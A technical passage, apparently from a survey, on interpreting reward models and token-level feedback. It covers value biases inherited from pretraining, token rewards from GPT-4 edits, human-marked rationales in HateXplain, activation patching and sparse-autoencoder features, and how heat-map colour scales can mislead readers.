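Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They took the models from the leaderboard of the RewardBench benchmark. The models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and each is built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. The table shows tokens near the top and bottom of two models' rankings. Both models come from the same developer, but their scores are not on a common scale.

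| | Gemma-based model, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" (4.47), "sonder" (4.22) | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE" (3.25), "LIFE" (3.20) |
| Near the bottom | "Hitler" (−9.56), "murderers" (−9.50), various slurs | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), ".startswith" (−11.00) |

The Gemma-based model gives its lowest scores mostly to violence and abuse, while the Llama-based model gives them mostly to fragments of computer code.

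In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced part of the difference to the underlying language models. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared the ranks of words about achieving one's own goals, such as "success", with those of words about relationships, such as "friends". For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked the goal words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B before any preference training. A highlight on "freedom" could therefore be fully faithful to the reward model but reflect the text Llama learned from more than the preferences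 of the people who compared responses.

In the original study, replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question changed the scores very little, but replacing it with "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". The models also distinguished more finely among positive words when asked for the best thing. When asked for the worst, they distinguished more finely among negative words on average, though only five of the ten models showed this.

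Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, whereas a person explaining why "love" is a good answer would be unlikely to mention how common the word is. The pattern arises partly because positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive or negative each word is. The effect of word frequency remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

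### Rankings from Eloeverything

The same study compared the reward models' rankings with a human ranking from Eloeverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

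The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, two rankings put a random pair of items in the same order with probability (1 + τ)/2. The average τ between a model and people was 0.29, so they agreed on about 64% of pairs. Two different models agreed on about 78% (τ = 0.55). Among the 100 items that people ranked lowest, models and people agreed on only 54% of pairs, barely more than chance.

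| Item | People's rank | Average rank across models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked the Holocaust last, while most models ranked it much higher.

Some of the disagreement comes from the comparison itself. Eloeverything's users saw pictures, had not been asked for the greatest thing ever, and are probably not a representative sample. Some items had only six comparisons. But the low rank of "Black people" is hard to explain by pictures or wording. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity terms appear too often in the rejected responses of safety training data, so the models learn to avoid the words themselves. A faithful highlight would show such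 a penalty wherever it affects the score, even if it looks wrong to a reader.

### Learning from edited tokens

Developers can also train a teacher on judgements about individual tokens. People rarely supply these, so *TLCR* (2024) obtained them from GPT-4. For each preference pair, GPT-4 received both responses and rewrote the rejected one to improve it, changing as little as possible. A standard algorithm then found the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns the old text into the new one. Tokens GPT-4 removed or replaced count as negative, tokens it put in count as positive, and the rest are neutral.

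If GPT-4 changes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "Sydney" is labelled negative and "Canberra" positive. In longer answers, the labels don't separate mistakes from the errors that follow from them. To correct the multiplication "60 + 48 = 108" from an earlier section, GPT-4 would have to change both "48" and "108", and both would be labelled negative, although "108" is wrong only because "48" is.

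The labels train a discriminator, a version of Llama-2-7B that reads a token with the text before it and estimates the probability D that the token is positive. Its target is 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative ones and 0.5 for neutral ones. The token's reward is

r = 2D − 1,

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that in a certain context the edits make a token positive 60% of the time, neutral 30% and negative 10%. The best estimate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75, which gives a reward of 0.5. This is the share of positive labels minus the share of negative ones. A reward near zero can therefore mean either that GPT-4 nearly always leaves the token alone or that it adds and removes the token equally often.

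This avoids a problem with RED, which builds its highlights from prefix scores that the reward model does not use to judge the response. Here each token's colour shows the discriminator's actual judgement of that token. The colour still doesn't show which earlier words led to the judgement, or whether the judgement is right. In one of the paper's examples, the discriminator gives a negative score to "Elon Musk" as the head of the food company Mars. In another, it marks down "samoosa", which the paper calls an apparent spelling error, although it is the usual South African spelling.

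The discriminator agreed with 81.4% of GPT-4's labels on test data. *TLCR* presents this as evidence of alignment with human preferences, but no person had labelled the tokens. The paper also doesn't report how common each label was. Because GPT-4 made as few changes as it could, most tokens may have been neutral, in which case always guessing "neutral" might also have scored well.

A Llama-2-7B student trained with the token rewards scored 5.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.68 for ordinary PPO with one reward per response and 4.89 when the token rewards were only −1, 0 or 1. PPO with GPT-4's rewritten responses but no token rewards scored only 4.21, so the rewritten text alone doesn't explain the gain. Five people compared four students' answers to 100 prompts and gave the student trained with token rewards 45% of their votes, where an even split would be 25%. Responses grew longer when the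 researchers left out the negative rewards, because extra tokens could add reward but not reduce it, and shorter when they left out the positive ones, because extra tokens could then only reduce it.

Several later methods score tokens without any edits by GPT-4. The scorer Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 learns from ordinary preference pairs, and the Shapley methods of Koo and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues use an existing reward model. However, these methods have no labels that identify a particular word as wrong.

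### Words that annotators mark

People have marked individual words for some value judgements, most notably hate speech. In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and had three people label each one as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people then marked the words that could justify the label. They marked an average of about 5.5 tokens per post.

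The marks record a justification, which may differ from what led the annotator to the judgement. In some cases, someone else marked the words because the annotator who chose the label was no longer available.

Mathew and colleagues used the dataset to test highlights from classifiers trained on its labels. Like reward models, these classifiers learn from people's value judgements. The test compared each classifier's five highest-scoring tokens with the human marks. A highlight counts as a match if the tokens it shares with a human mark make up more than half of all the tokens in either. If a person and a classifier each mark five tokens, they must share at least four to match, because four shared tokens give an overlap of 4/6 (67%) and three give only 3/7 (43%).

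The table compares this agreement with deletion tests on the same classifiers. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, and a negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident with only the highlighted tokens than with the full text. The recurrent network is an older design that reads a text one word at a time.

| Classifier | Highlights from | Agreement with people (F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
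|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Attention | 0.167 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network | LIME | 0.162 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Recurrent network trained on marked words | Attention | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Recurrent network trained on marked words | LIME | 0.174 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT trained on marked words | Attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
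| BERT trained on marked words | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

For every classifier, attention agrees with people better than LIME does, but LIME has better sufficiency in all four cases and better comprehensiveness in three. These two tests favour LIME because it gets its scores by removing tokens, but that is no reason to trust a ranking by agreement with people instead.

Training on the marked words penalises the classifier when its attention differs from the human marks. For the recurrent network, this raised the agreement between its attention highlights and those marks from 0.167 to 0.222. Comprehensiveness barely changed and sufficiency got worse. The highlights became more plausible, but the classifier's decisions depended on them no more than before.

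Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, tested newer training methods on the same dataset and found a much larger gap. The BERT classifier from the original study had an agreement of 0.120 and a comprehensiveness of 0.424. With a newer way of fitting BERT's attention to the marked words, agreement rose to 0.539 while comprehensiveness was 0.417. Sufficiency improved from 0.160 to about zero, which means the highlighted words alone were enough to maintain the prediction, but removing them weakened it no more than before. This could happen if other words in the post also support the label, as with repeated opinions in film reviews.

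People also disagree with each other about which words matter. Muscato and colleagues studied two datasets, HateXplain and a collection of Portuguese comments, and measured an average overlap between annotators of 0.35 on one and 0.67 on the other. At 0.35, a typical pair of annotators would fail the matching test used for the classifiers.

One post in their paper insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech, and one called it merely offensive. Only the annotator who called it offensive marked "idiot", "refugees" and "culture". A majority vote would drop these words, and a classifier that highlighted "idiot" would lose points even though one annotator had marked it too. Part of the disagreement about words therefore reflects disagreement about the judgement itself.

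Eye-tracking would avoid asking people to explain themselves. Muscato and colleagues mention Gaze4Hate, a hate speech dataset from 2024 that includes annotators' gaze, but leave it out of their experiments because its design is more complex and it has many more annotators. Gaze would still need careful interpretation, since people may look longer at a word because it is rare or hard to read.

Most other datasets of this kind cover simpler judgements. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) uses tweets and film reviews with marked words, where the label is only positive or negative.

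### Words that help people and words that help models

The words people mark as important can overlap fairly well with those a gradient method picks, but many can still differ. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied questions about everyday physics, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster. A teacher model wrote a short explanation for each correct answer. The researchers used integrated gradients to pick the 15 tokens in each explanation that most affected a small model's answer. For about 2,000 questions, they also paid people to mark at most 15 words needed to answer.

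The gradient method highlighted 73% of the words people marked. Random marks would have scored about 41%, since the explanations averaged 36 tokens. But people marked only 59% of the tokens the method highlighted.

The researchers then trained students to give the answer followed by one of the two sets of words. The table shows their accuracy.

| Student | Answer only | With words people marked | With tokens from integrated gradients |
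|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.05% | 67.06% | 71.26% |
| Phi-1.5 | 76.82% | 78.44% | 82.69% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.39% | 74.77% | 79.03% |

The tokens from integrated gradients helped every student by about four points more than the human marks did. This may be partly because there were more of them, since the precision and recall figures imply that people marked roughly 12 words per explanation, compared with 15 for integrated gradients. The result shows that people's choices are not the best standard for what a model can use, but, like other training results, it doesn't prove that the gradient highlights are faithful.

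### Cues that no annotator would mark

Human marks can measure plausibility, but the teacher may rely on something people would never think to mark. Christian and colleagues found an example when they searched for short, high-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing ever. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, no single token scored above 4.56, but "\*\* LOVE \*\*", with the asterisks that mark bold text, scored 9.05.

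A highlight can match human judgement more closely while being less faithful to what drives the teacher's score. A person asked which part makes this answer good would mark "LOVE", but adding the asterisks raised the score by about 4.5 points. Highlighting the asterisks as well as "LOVE" would therefore be more faithful but match the person's choice less closely. This example came from a search for extreme scores, so bold text may not raise the scores of ordinary responses as much.

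A highlight can be both plausible and faithful even when the classifier labels a post for a bad reason. Mathew and colleagues cite earlier findings that hate speech classifiers may label harmless comments as toxic just because they mention a group that is often attacked. In a hateful post about that group, annotators may well mark the group's name too, since it identifies the target. The classifier's highlight then matches theirs, and removing the name may lower its score. But the annotators object to what the post says about the group, not to the name itself, which is what triggers the classifier.

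Testing the classifier on a harmless post that mentions the same group can show which explanation is right. HateXplain includes such a test. It checks whether a classifier gives harmless posts about a group lower toxicity scores than toxic posts about something else. Training BERT on the marked words raised its result from 0.709 to 0.745, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its attention highlights agreed slightly less with people's after this training, so agreement alone would not have revealed the improvement.

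It makes more sense to test faithfulness before comparing highlights with human marks, because the comparison alone doesn't show whether a mismatch comes from the teacher or the highlight. If removing the asterisks lowers the reward as much as the highlight suggests, the mismatch is useful information about the teacher, and its developers can correct the training data. If removing them doesn't change the reward, the highlight is wrong.

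One can also create a case where the right answer is known without asking anyone. In their study of inherited biases, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, then checked which ways of comparing it with the original would recover those words. The raw log-ratio had trouble with very improbable tokens, whose log-probabilities can differ greatly for no good reason. The most successful measure multiplied the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

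score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability under the original model and q the probability under the changed one. Tokens that rise from 20% to 80% and from 0.001% to 0.004% have the same log-ratio, but their weighted scores are 0.69 and 0.00003.

The weighting suits a search through a whole vocabulary for the words a model is most likely to use. It would suit colouring a finished response less well, because it would almost hide a rare error like "250k" in the job-offer summary, even though the student has already written it. The idea of planting a preference carries over better to highlighting. Developers could train a reward model to favour responses that contain a semicolon, confirm that adding one raises the score, and count how often each highlighting method marks it. If human marks were the standard, those correct highlights would all count as mistakes.

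## Looking inside the reward model: contribution against intervention

Removing the asterisks from "\*\* LOVE \*\*" shows whether a reward model's score depends on them, but not how they affect it. To find out how, researchers can calculate how much each part of the model adds to the score, or change a part and measure how the score changes. These two methods can identify very different parts as important.

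### From the last token to a single number

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, keeps an internal vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. Each of its 32 layers adds to these vectors twice. An attention block adds information from the tokens so far, and an MLP block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the reward head uses only the vector h at the final position:

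reward = w · h + b,

where w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. If the vector had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = 0.2, the reward would be 1.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The formula has no term for any earlier token. In the answer "60 + 48 = 108", the wrong "48" can affect the score only if attention blocks carry information about it to the final position, directly or through the tokens in between.

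The vector h is the sum of a starting vector and everything the blocks added to it at the final position, so the score splits into a sum as well. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, calculates each block's contribution by multiplying what it added by w. Suppose the vector above started as (1, 0), the attention block added (1, 1.5) and the MLP block added (1, −0.5). The contributions are 0.5, −1.0 and 1.0, which again give 0.7 with the constant. (A real model also rescales h just before the head, so the contributions are exact only if one treats the scaling factor as fixed.)

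Nadaf's reward lens stops the sum after a given layer to get a provisional reward. He applied it to about 695 preference pairs with Skywork and another reward model, ArmoRM. Half of the final gap between the two responses appeared only about 90% of the way through Skywork's layers, compared with 64% to 78% for ArmoRM, depending on the type of pair. The reward lens applies the head after every layer at the last token, so it shows at which layer a preference appears but not which words produced it. RED, which scores every prefix, instead applies the head after the last layer at every token.

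### Changing one block at a time

Activation patching runs the model on the preferred response but replaces one block's output with its output for the rejected response. The later layers then continue from the altered state. If the reward changes a lot, it depends on that block's output.

Nadaf patched all 64 blocks of both models in turn. The table shows the three largest contributions and the three largest patching effects for Skywork on a pair of responses that differ in helpfulness. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

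| Block with a large contribution | Contribution | Block with a large patching effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 31 | 5.60 | MLP, layer 0 | 30.31 |
| MLP, layer 30 | 1.90 | MLP, layer 1 | 11.53 |
| MLP, layer 29 | 0.91 | Attention, layer 0 | 6.09 |

Patching the late blocks that made large contributions had almost no effect, while the early blocks with large patching effects made unremarkable contributions. On another pair, which differed in correctness, patching attention blocks in layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects.

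Nadaf then ranked the 64 blocks by the size of their contributions and by the size of their patching effects, ignoring signs. The table gives the rank correlation between the two.

| Pair | Skywork | p-value | ArmoRM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | +0.125 | 0.325 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | +0.075 | 0.556 |
| Mean | −0.256 | | −0.027 | |

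Contribution and patching disagree partly because they are defined differently. A block's contribution includes only what it adds at the final position. If an early MLP block helps the model recognise "48" as a mistake, it does so at the position of "48", so its contribution doesn't include this work. Patching replaces the block's output at earlier positions too, so it can detect that work.

### What six comparisons can show

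Each correlation comes from a single preference pair. The p-values treat the 64 blocks as independent observations, so they don't show whether another pair would give a similar result. Even if those p-values are accepted, only the helpfulness result for Skywork would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests. The *reward-lens* documentation sensibly recommends patching to confirm any important claim. However, it describes the correlations as "never positive", when two of the six are positive.

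The evidence about contributions is much broader than the evidence from patching. The last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every dimension in both models. On Skywork, patching takes about 30 minutes per pair, while computing contributions takes 10 seconds. Patching thirty pairs for each of the three dimensions would still take only about 45 hours on one GPU.

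The ArmoRM results have an additional problem because they measure contributions to an average rating, not to the score ArmoRM actually gives. ArmoRM rates a response on 19 objectives and combines the ratings differently depending on the prompt, but the library uses a plain average of the 19 sets of weights.

The library's patching method may also explain part of the result. It copies activity by position, up to the length of the shorter response, so the 20th token of one response receives activity from the 20th token of the other, even if one is "safe" and the other is a comma. The patched model may therefore be processing a jumble that resembles neither response. In the helpfulness example, patching the first MLP block changed the reward by 30.31, almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between the responses in a helpfulness pair. A change that large looks more like damage than a transfer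 of one response's quality to the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reduces this problem by matching corresponding parts of two prompts before patching.

Nadaf attributes the small effects of late blocks to redundancy, but this cannot explain the small effect of the last MLP block, because no later block exists to compensate for the change. Apart from the final rescaling, patching this block at the final position must change the reward by exactly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. One possible explanation is that the preferred response was longer, so the copying stopped before its final position and patching the block could not affect the reward. Another is that 5.60 was the block's contribution to the preferred response alone, and it added nearly as much to the rejected one. In either case, the sharpest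 contrast in the study may reveal little about how the model works.

Compensation is a real possibility for earlier blocks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied it in four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Of 81 later units they tested, 52 pushed against those neurons, even in the unaltered model. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to a score and a later unit always subtracts a third of that. Removing the neuron lowers the score by only 2.0, because the later unit's subtraction disappears too. A small effect from removing a part therefore doesn't prove that the part does little.

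Early blocks can also have large effects simply because later blocks depend on them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* that deletions in the early layers of language models disrupt the layers that follow, while deletions in late layers change the output directly.

There are good reasons to expect contributions and patching effects to differ in reward models, but six comparisons are too few to show how much they usually differ. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows a sensible procedure. It uses contributions only to choose which attention heads to test, then both removes and patches those heads.

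The study gives a reason to distrust highlights built by tracing only direct contributions to the score. A block that adds 5.60 at the final position may just be passing on what earlier blocks computed at "48". The study compares blocks rather than tokens, though, so it doesn't show that any particular highlight is wrong.

### Patching at a single token

Patching can also target one position in the text instead of a whole block. Nadaf leaves this for future work, but Vasava and Jiang (2026) did it in *Beyond Scores* with Themis and Prometheus, two language models trained to rate summaries from 1 to 5. These models have no reward head and write their rating as a token, but like a reward model, they have to bring information about the summary to the final position.

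GPT-4o inserted errors into correct summaries and recorded which tokens it changed. Vasava and Jiang then ran the judge on the faulty summary and restored the activity from the correct one, layer by layer, in six tokens starting at the error. They measured

effect = (patched − faulty) / (correct − faulty),

using the judge's expected rating. If the correct summary gets 4.0, the faulty one 2.0 and the patched run 3.5, the effect is 0.75.

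MLP blocks had an effect mainly in layers 0 to 5 and at the altered token itself. For wrong names and numbers, attention in the middle layers also had an effect at that token, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as the judge looking up the fact in the article. At the final position in Themis, attention mattered most in layers 13 to 15, and MLP blocks mattered more than attention from about layer 17. The rating became readable around layer 26. If scalar reward models work similarly, this would explain why early blocks can matter to the score even though late blocks contribute most to it.

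The experiment shows that the judges react to the incorrect words in a summary and not just to a general impression of it. But Vasava and Jiang kept only pairs whose rating changed, and they patched where they already knew the error was instead of searching the whole summary for the most important tokens. For negations, wrong pronouns, wrong tenses and changes in word order, attention had only weak effects near the error. They think the comparison happens later, when the final position attends to tokens outside the six they patched.

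The same experiment would work on a reward model with two responses that differ in one token, such as "60 + 48 = 108" and "60 + 42 = 108". Their positions match, which avoids the jumble. Restoring the starting vector at "48" is equivalent to the token-replacement test from an earlier section. Restoring the vector in higher layers shows up to which layer the score still depends on that position. If restoring it recovers the score in layer 5 but not in layer 20, the information about "48" has moved to other positions by layer 20.

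The information behind a judgement may have moved to a token with no content of its own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment where Gemma-3-27B chose between two tasks. The experiment replaced the activity at the marker that ends the user's turn with activity from a run with the tasks in the opposite order. This flipped the choice in 56.9% of cases. Highlighting that marker would correctly show where the choice is stored, but not which words led to it.

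### Features that respond to particular text

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as web addresses. One can colour each token in a response by how active a feature is there, then switch the feature off to see whether the reward depends on it.

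In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs (2024) did this with a reward model built on GPT-J, an older open language model. He used gradients to shortlist 300 of the 32,000 features in a layer, then switched off each one to measure its real effect. Switching off a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised the reward of a response with that phrase from 4.79 to 6.02. The reward of the other response in the pair didn't change, because the feature was inactive there.

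This comes close to locating the text behind a judgement. Switching off a feature changes the internal vectors only at tokens where the feature is active, so the difference of 1.23 comes from those tokens, but it reflects only what this feature represents about them. In other tests, Riggs found that adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France greatly increased its reward. Switching off four related features removed the whole increase for one wording of the answer but only part of it for another.

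A commenter asked whether one could find the same quirks by reading high-scoring responses and editing them. Riggs replied that edits often change several things at once. For example, shortening a response may also remove its final punctuation, which the features can reveal.

Other researchers have looked for features without tying them to particular words in a response. *SAFER* (2025) identifies safety-related features in a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so a score can be traced to a few features, though not to the words that activated them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features whose activity changes when a rewording reverses the model's preference, but averages that activity over all the tokens in a response.

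Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, also averaged over tokens to find features that respond to formatting. They compared 500 Markdown responses with plain-text versions of the same responses and selected the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. Most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3. One responds to double asterisks, as in "\*\* LOVE \*\*".

Switching off the ten features in six reward models raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on test pairs where the wrong response had the better formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the correct response had the better formatting, and by only 1.0 point where the formatting was the same. The models' judgements evidently depended on formatting. Applying this test to one token would require care, because the autoencoder reproduces the internal vectors imperfectly. In the layers Sun and colleagues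 used, this error alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points. A fair comparison would use the reproduced vectors both with and without the feature.

A feature's activity also doesn't show how much a reward model relies on it. When Sun and colleagues switched off the features they had selected for Skywork in Tulu, another Llama-based reward model, Tulu's accuracy on pairs with a better-formatted correct response fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. With features selected for Tulu itself, it fell only to 86.4%. They explain that the models share these features but use them differently in scoring. Colouring the asterisks by a shared feature's activity could therefore look nearly the same for two reward models, even if one model's score depends on the asterisks far more than the other's.

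## How scores become coloured text

Whoever draws a heat-map decides which tokens to colour, how strongly to colour them and which response to show. These choices don't change the teacher or its scores, but they can make the same scores look very different, make different scores look alike, or hide the most important token.

### One list, three pictures

Suppose a student writes "Mozart was French and wrote over forty symphonies", in which "French" is the error. Each word is one token, and the scores are log-ratios. In the last column, the score furthest from zero gets full colour, and the others get colour in proportion to their distance from zero. Positive scores are green and negative scores are red.

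| Word | Score | Three highest scores | Scores beyond ±0.1 | Scale fitted to this response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart | 0.02 | | | 5% green |
| was | 0.05 | marked | | 13% green |
| French | −0.40 | | marked | 100% red |
| and | 0.06 | marked | | 15% green |
| wrote | 0.04 | | | 10% green |
| over | 0.07 | marked | | 18% green |
| forty | −0.03 | | | 8% red |
| symphonies | 0.01 | | | 3% green |

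The top-three rule marks "was", "and" and "over" but omits "French", whose score is almost six times as far from zero as any other. A threshold of 0.1 marks only "French".

The fitted scale also makes "French" stand out, but it hides how large the score is. A score of −0.40 means the teacher gives the word about two thirds of the probability that the comparison model gives it. In another response the strongest score might be −4.0, which means less than a fiftieth of the probability, and that word would be the same full red. A score only 0.02 from zero would also get full colour if it were the strongest in its response.

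### Direction and zero

Kwon and colleagues used the top-three rule for the photosynthesis answer, ranking tokens by how much they raised the value, so a token that lowers the value gets no mark unless fewer than three tokens raise it. If someone replaced "chlorophyll" with "haemoglobin" and the value fell sharply, the figure wouldn't show the fall. Ranking by the absolute size of the change would bring "French" into the top three, but "over" and "and" would stay there, in the same red.

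For the job-offer summary, Rafailov and colleagues used shades of one colour, darker for higher scores. If such a scale ran from the lowest to the highest score in the Mozart sentence, the error, "French", would have no colour, and every other word would have at least 79% of the darkest shade.

Two colours show direction better if white stands for zero. If the scale runs from full red at −0.40 to full green at 0.07, white falls halfway, at about −0.17, and "forty" is coloured green although its score is negative. Symmetric limits around zero prevent this.

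*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) uses symmetric limits. Its scores come from self-distillation, with a teacher that sees information such as the verified answer to a maths problem. Red tokens are more probable under the teacher than under the student, and blue tokens are less probable. In Gensyn's FizzBuzz figure, red instead marks tokens that the feedback made less probable.

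Even with symmetric limits, white need not mean that a token makes no difference. Ardywibowo and colleagues derive the scores of an ideal teacher, whose guidance pushes the student in exactly the direction that raises its expected reward:

log p_teacher − log p_student = A / β − log Z.

Here A is the token's advantage, the student's expected reward after the token minus its expected reward before it. β is a positive constant, and Z is the average of e^(A/β) over all next tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. The advantages at a position average zero, so log Z is never negative. It lowers every score at that position by the same amount.

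Suppose β is 0.5 and the student has three possible next tokens. One has a probability of 50% and an advantage of zero. The other two have a probability of 25% each and advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. Then Z is 1.27 and log Z is 0.24, so the first token scores −0.24 and turns blue, although choosing it leaves the expected reward unchanged. Subtracting the average score at each position, which Nguyen and colleagues propose for other reasons, would make this token's score zero. Real teachers only approximate the ideal one, but the example shows that a faint blue tint over a whole response may be unrelated to its quality.

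### Thresholds and nats

Gensyn displays the FizzBuzz scores twice, first in graded colours and then with only three categories. In the second version, tokens scoring above 0.1 nats are green, tokens scoring below −0.1 nats are red, and the rest have no colour.

A nat is a difference of 1 between two natural logarithms, so one probability is about 2.72 times the other. A score of 0.1 nats means a token has become 10.5% more probable, and a score of −0.1 means it has become 9.5% less probable.

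With a threshold, tokens at −0.11 and −3.0 get the same red, while a token at −0.09 gets none. Only the graded version shows that the correct tokens changed far less than the faulty one. For longer maths answers, Gensyn plots the scores along the response instead of colouring the text, which makes the size of each score easy to see but leaves out the words.

One could base the threshold on scores that should be meaningless, for example by giving the teacher feedback on an unrelated problem and setting the threshold so that only 5% of tokens exceed it. In a 300-token response, about 15 tokens would still exceed it by chance. It also makes sense to add a top-k rule that marks at most the five strongest scores above the threshold, so that a response without any strong scores stays unmarked.

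### Limits shared between figures

Ardywibowo and colleagues compare ordinary self-distillation with their method, JOLT, which also trains the teacher. The figure shows each student's response to the same maths problem. Teacher and student disagree throughout much of the response under ordinary self-distillation, while the differences under JOLT are smaller and occur at fewer tokens.

The comparison works only because both responses have the same colour limits. If each had its own, the largest difference in each would get full colour, and JOLT's smaller differences could look just as strong. The paper uses the same limits only within a figure, so colours in the main figure may not match those in the appendix figure, which includes two more methods. Adding a method with larger differences would raise the limits and make the JOLT response look paler.

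JOLT's training also directly favours paler text, because it rewards the teacher for correct answers but penalises it for departing from the student's probabilities. Paleness alone doesn't make a teacher good, since a teacher that ignored the extra information completely would produce perfectly white text.

*OmniOPSD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognise emotion, sentiment and intent in short videos. The paper uses 600 responses to set colour limits of about ±1.421 nats, then applies the same limits to six of the model's responses. Any score beyond these limits gets full colour, so one extreme score can't make all the others look pale. In a response about a playful apology, "playful" scores 0.897 and gets 63% of full red. In another response it scores −1.478, slightly beyond the limit, and gets the same full blue as a score of −5 would. On this scale, "French" in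 the Mozart sentence would get only 28% of full colour.

### Two comparisons in one picture

The teacher in *OmniOPSD* sees the correct label for the video and a rationale, a description of the evidence written by another model. The background colour of each token shows

log p(token | label and rationale) − log p(token | label only).

Both terms include the label and come from the same model, so the score isolates the effect of the rationale.

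A thin strip below each token shows how much the teacher's and the student's probabilities differ across all possible next tokens. Cheng and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) if they have no tokens in common. The strip reaches full colour at 0.166.

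The background and the strip can give very different impressions of the same token. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "sad" and "calm", and the student writes "sad". The student gives it a probability of 10%, the teacher with only the label gives it 60%, and the teacher with the rationale gives it 62%. The label caused almost all of the change. The background score is 0.03, which is almost white, but the divergence between student and teacher is 0.159, so the strip has nearly its full colour. A reader who saw only the background might conclude that teacher and student agree about "sad", while a reader who saw only the strip might credit the rationale for the change.

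### Joining pieces into words

Tokenizers often split long or rare words, so a figure that colours whole words has to combine the scores of a split word's tokens. Log-ratios and changes in value can be added across a word, just as they can across a whole response, but scores from removing one token at a time can't.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "chlorophyll" into three pieces that score 0.50, 0.10 and 0.00. The sum is 0.60 and the average is 0.20. Later pieces often score close to zero because both models can predict them once the word has begun. Averaging therefore makes words with many pieces look less important than words with one.

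The colouring also depends on whether the threshold is applied before or after the scores of a word's pieces are summed. If the pieces score 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, none of them passes a threshold of 0.1, but the whole word does, at 0.15. Pieces that score 0.60 and −0.55 would each get a strong colour, while the word they form would get none, because its score is only 0.05.

### What readers perceive

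Readers may misjudge a word's score even when its colour is accurate. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), people rated the importance of words in heat-maps. Marking a neighbouring word significantly changed a word's rating, and the effect depended on which side the neighbour was on. In the Mozart sentence, the top-three rule marks the words on both sides of "French", which may affect how important "French" looks even though it is unmarked. Jacovi and colleagues also cite findings that word length distorts people's impressions, and question whether heat-maps should continue to colour single words.

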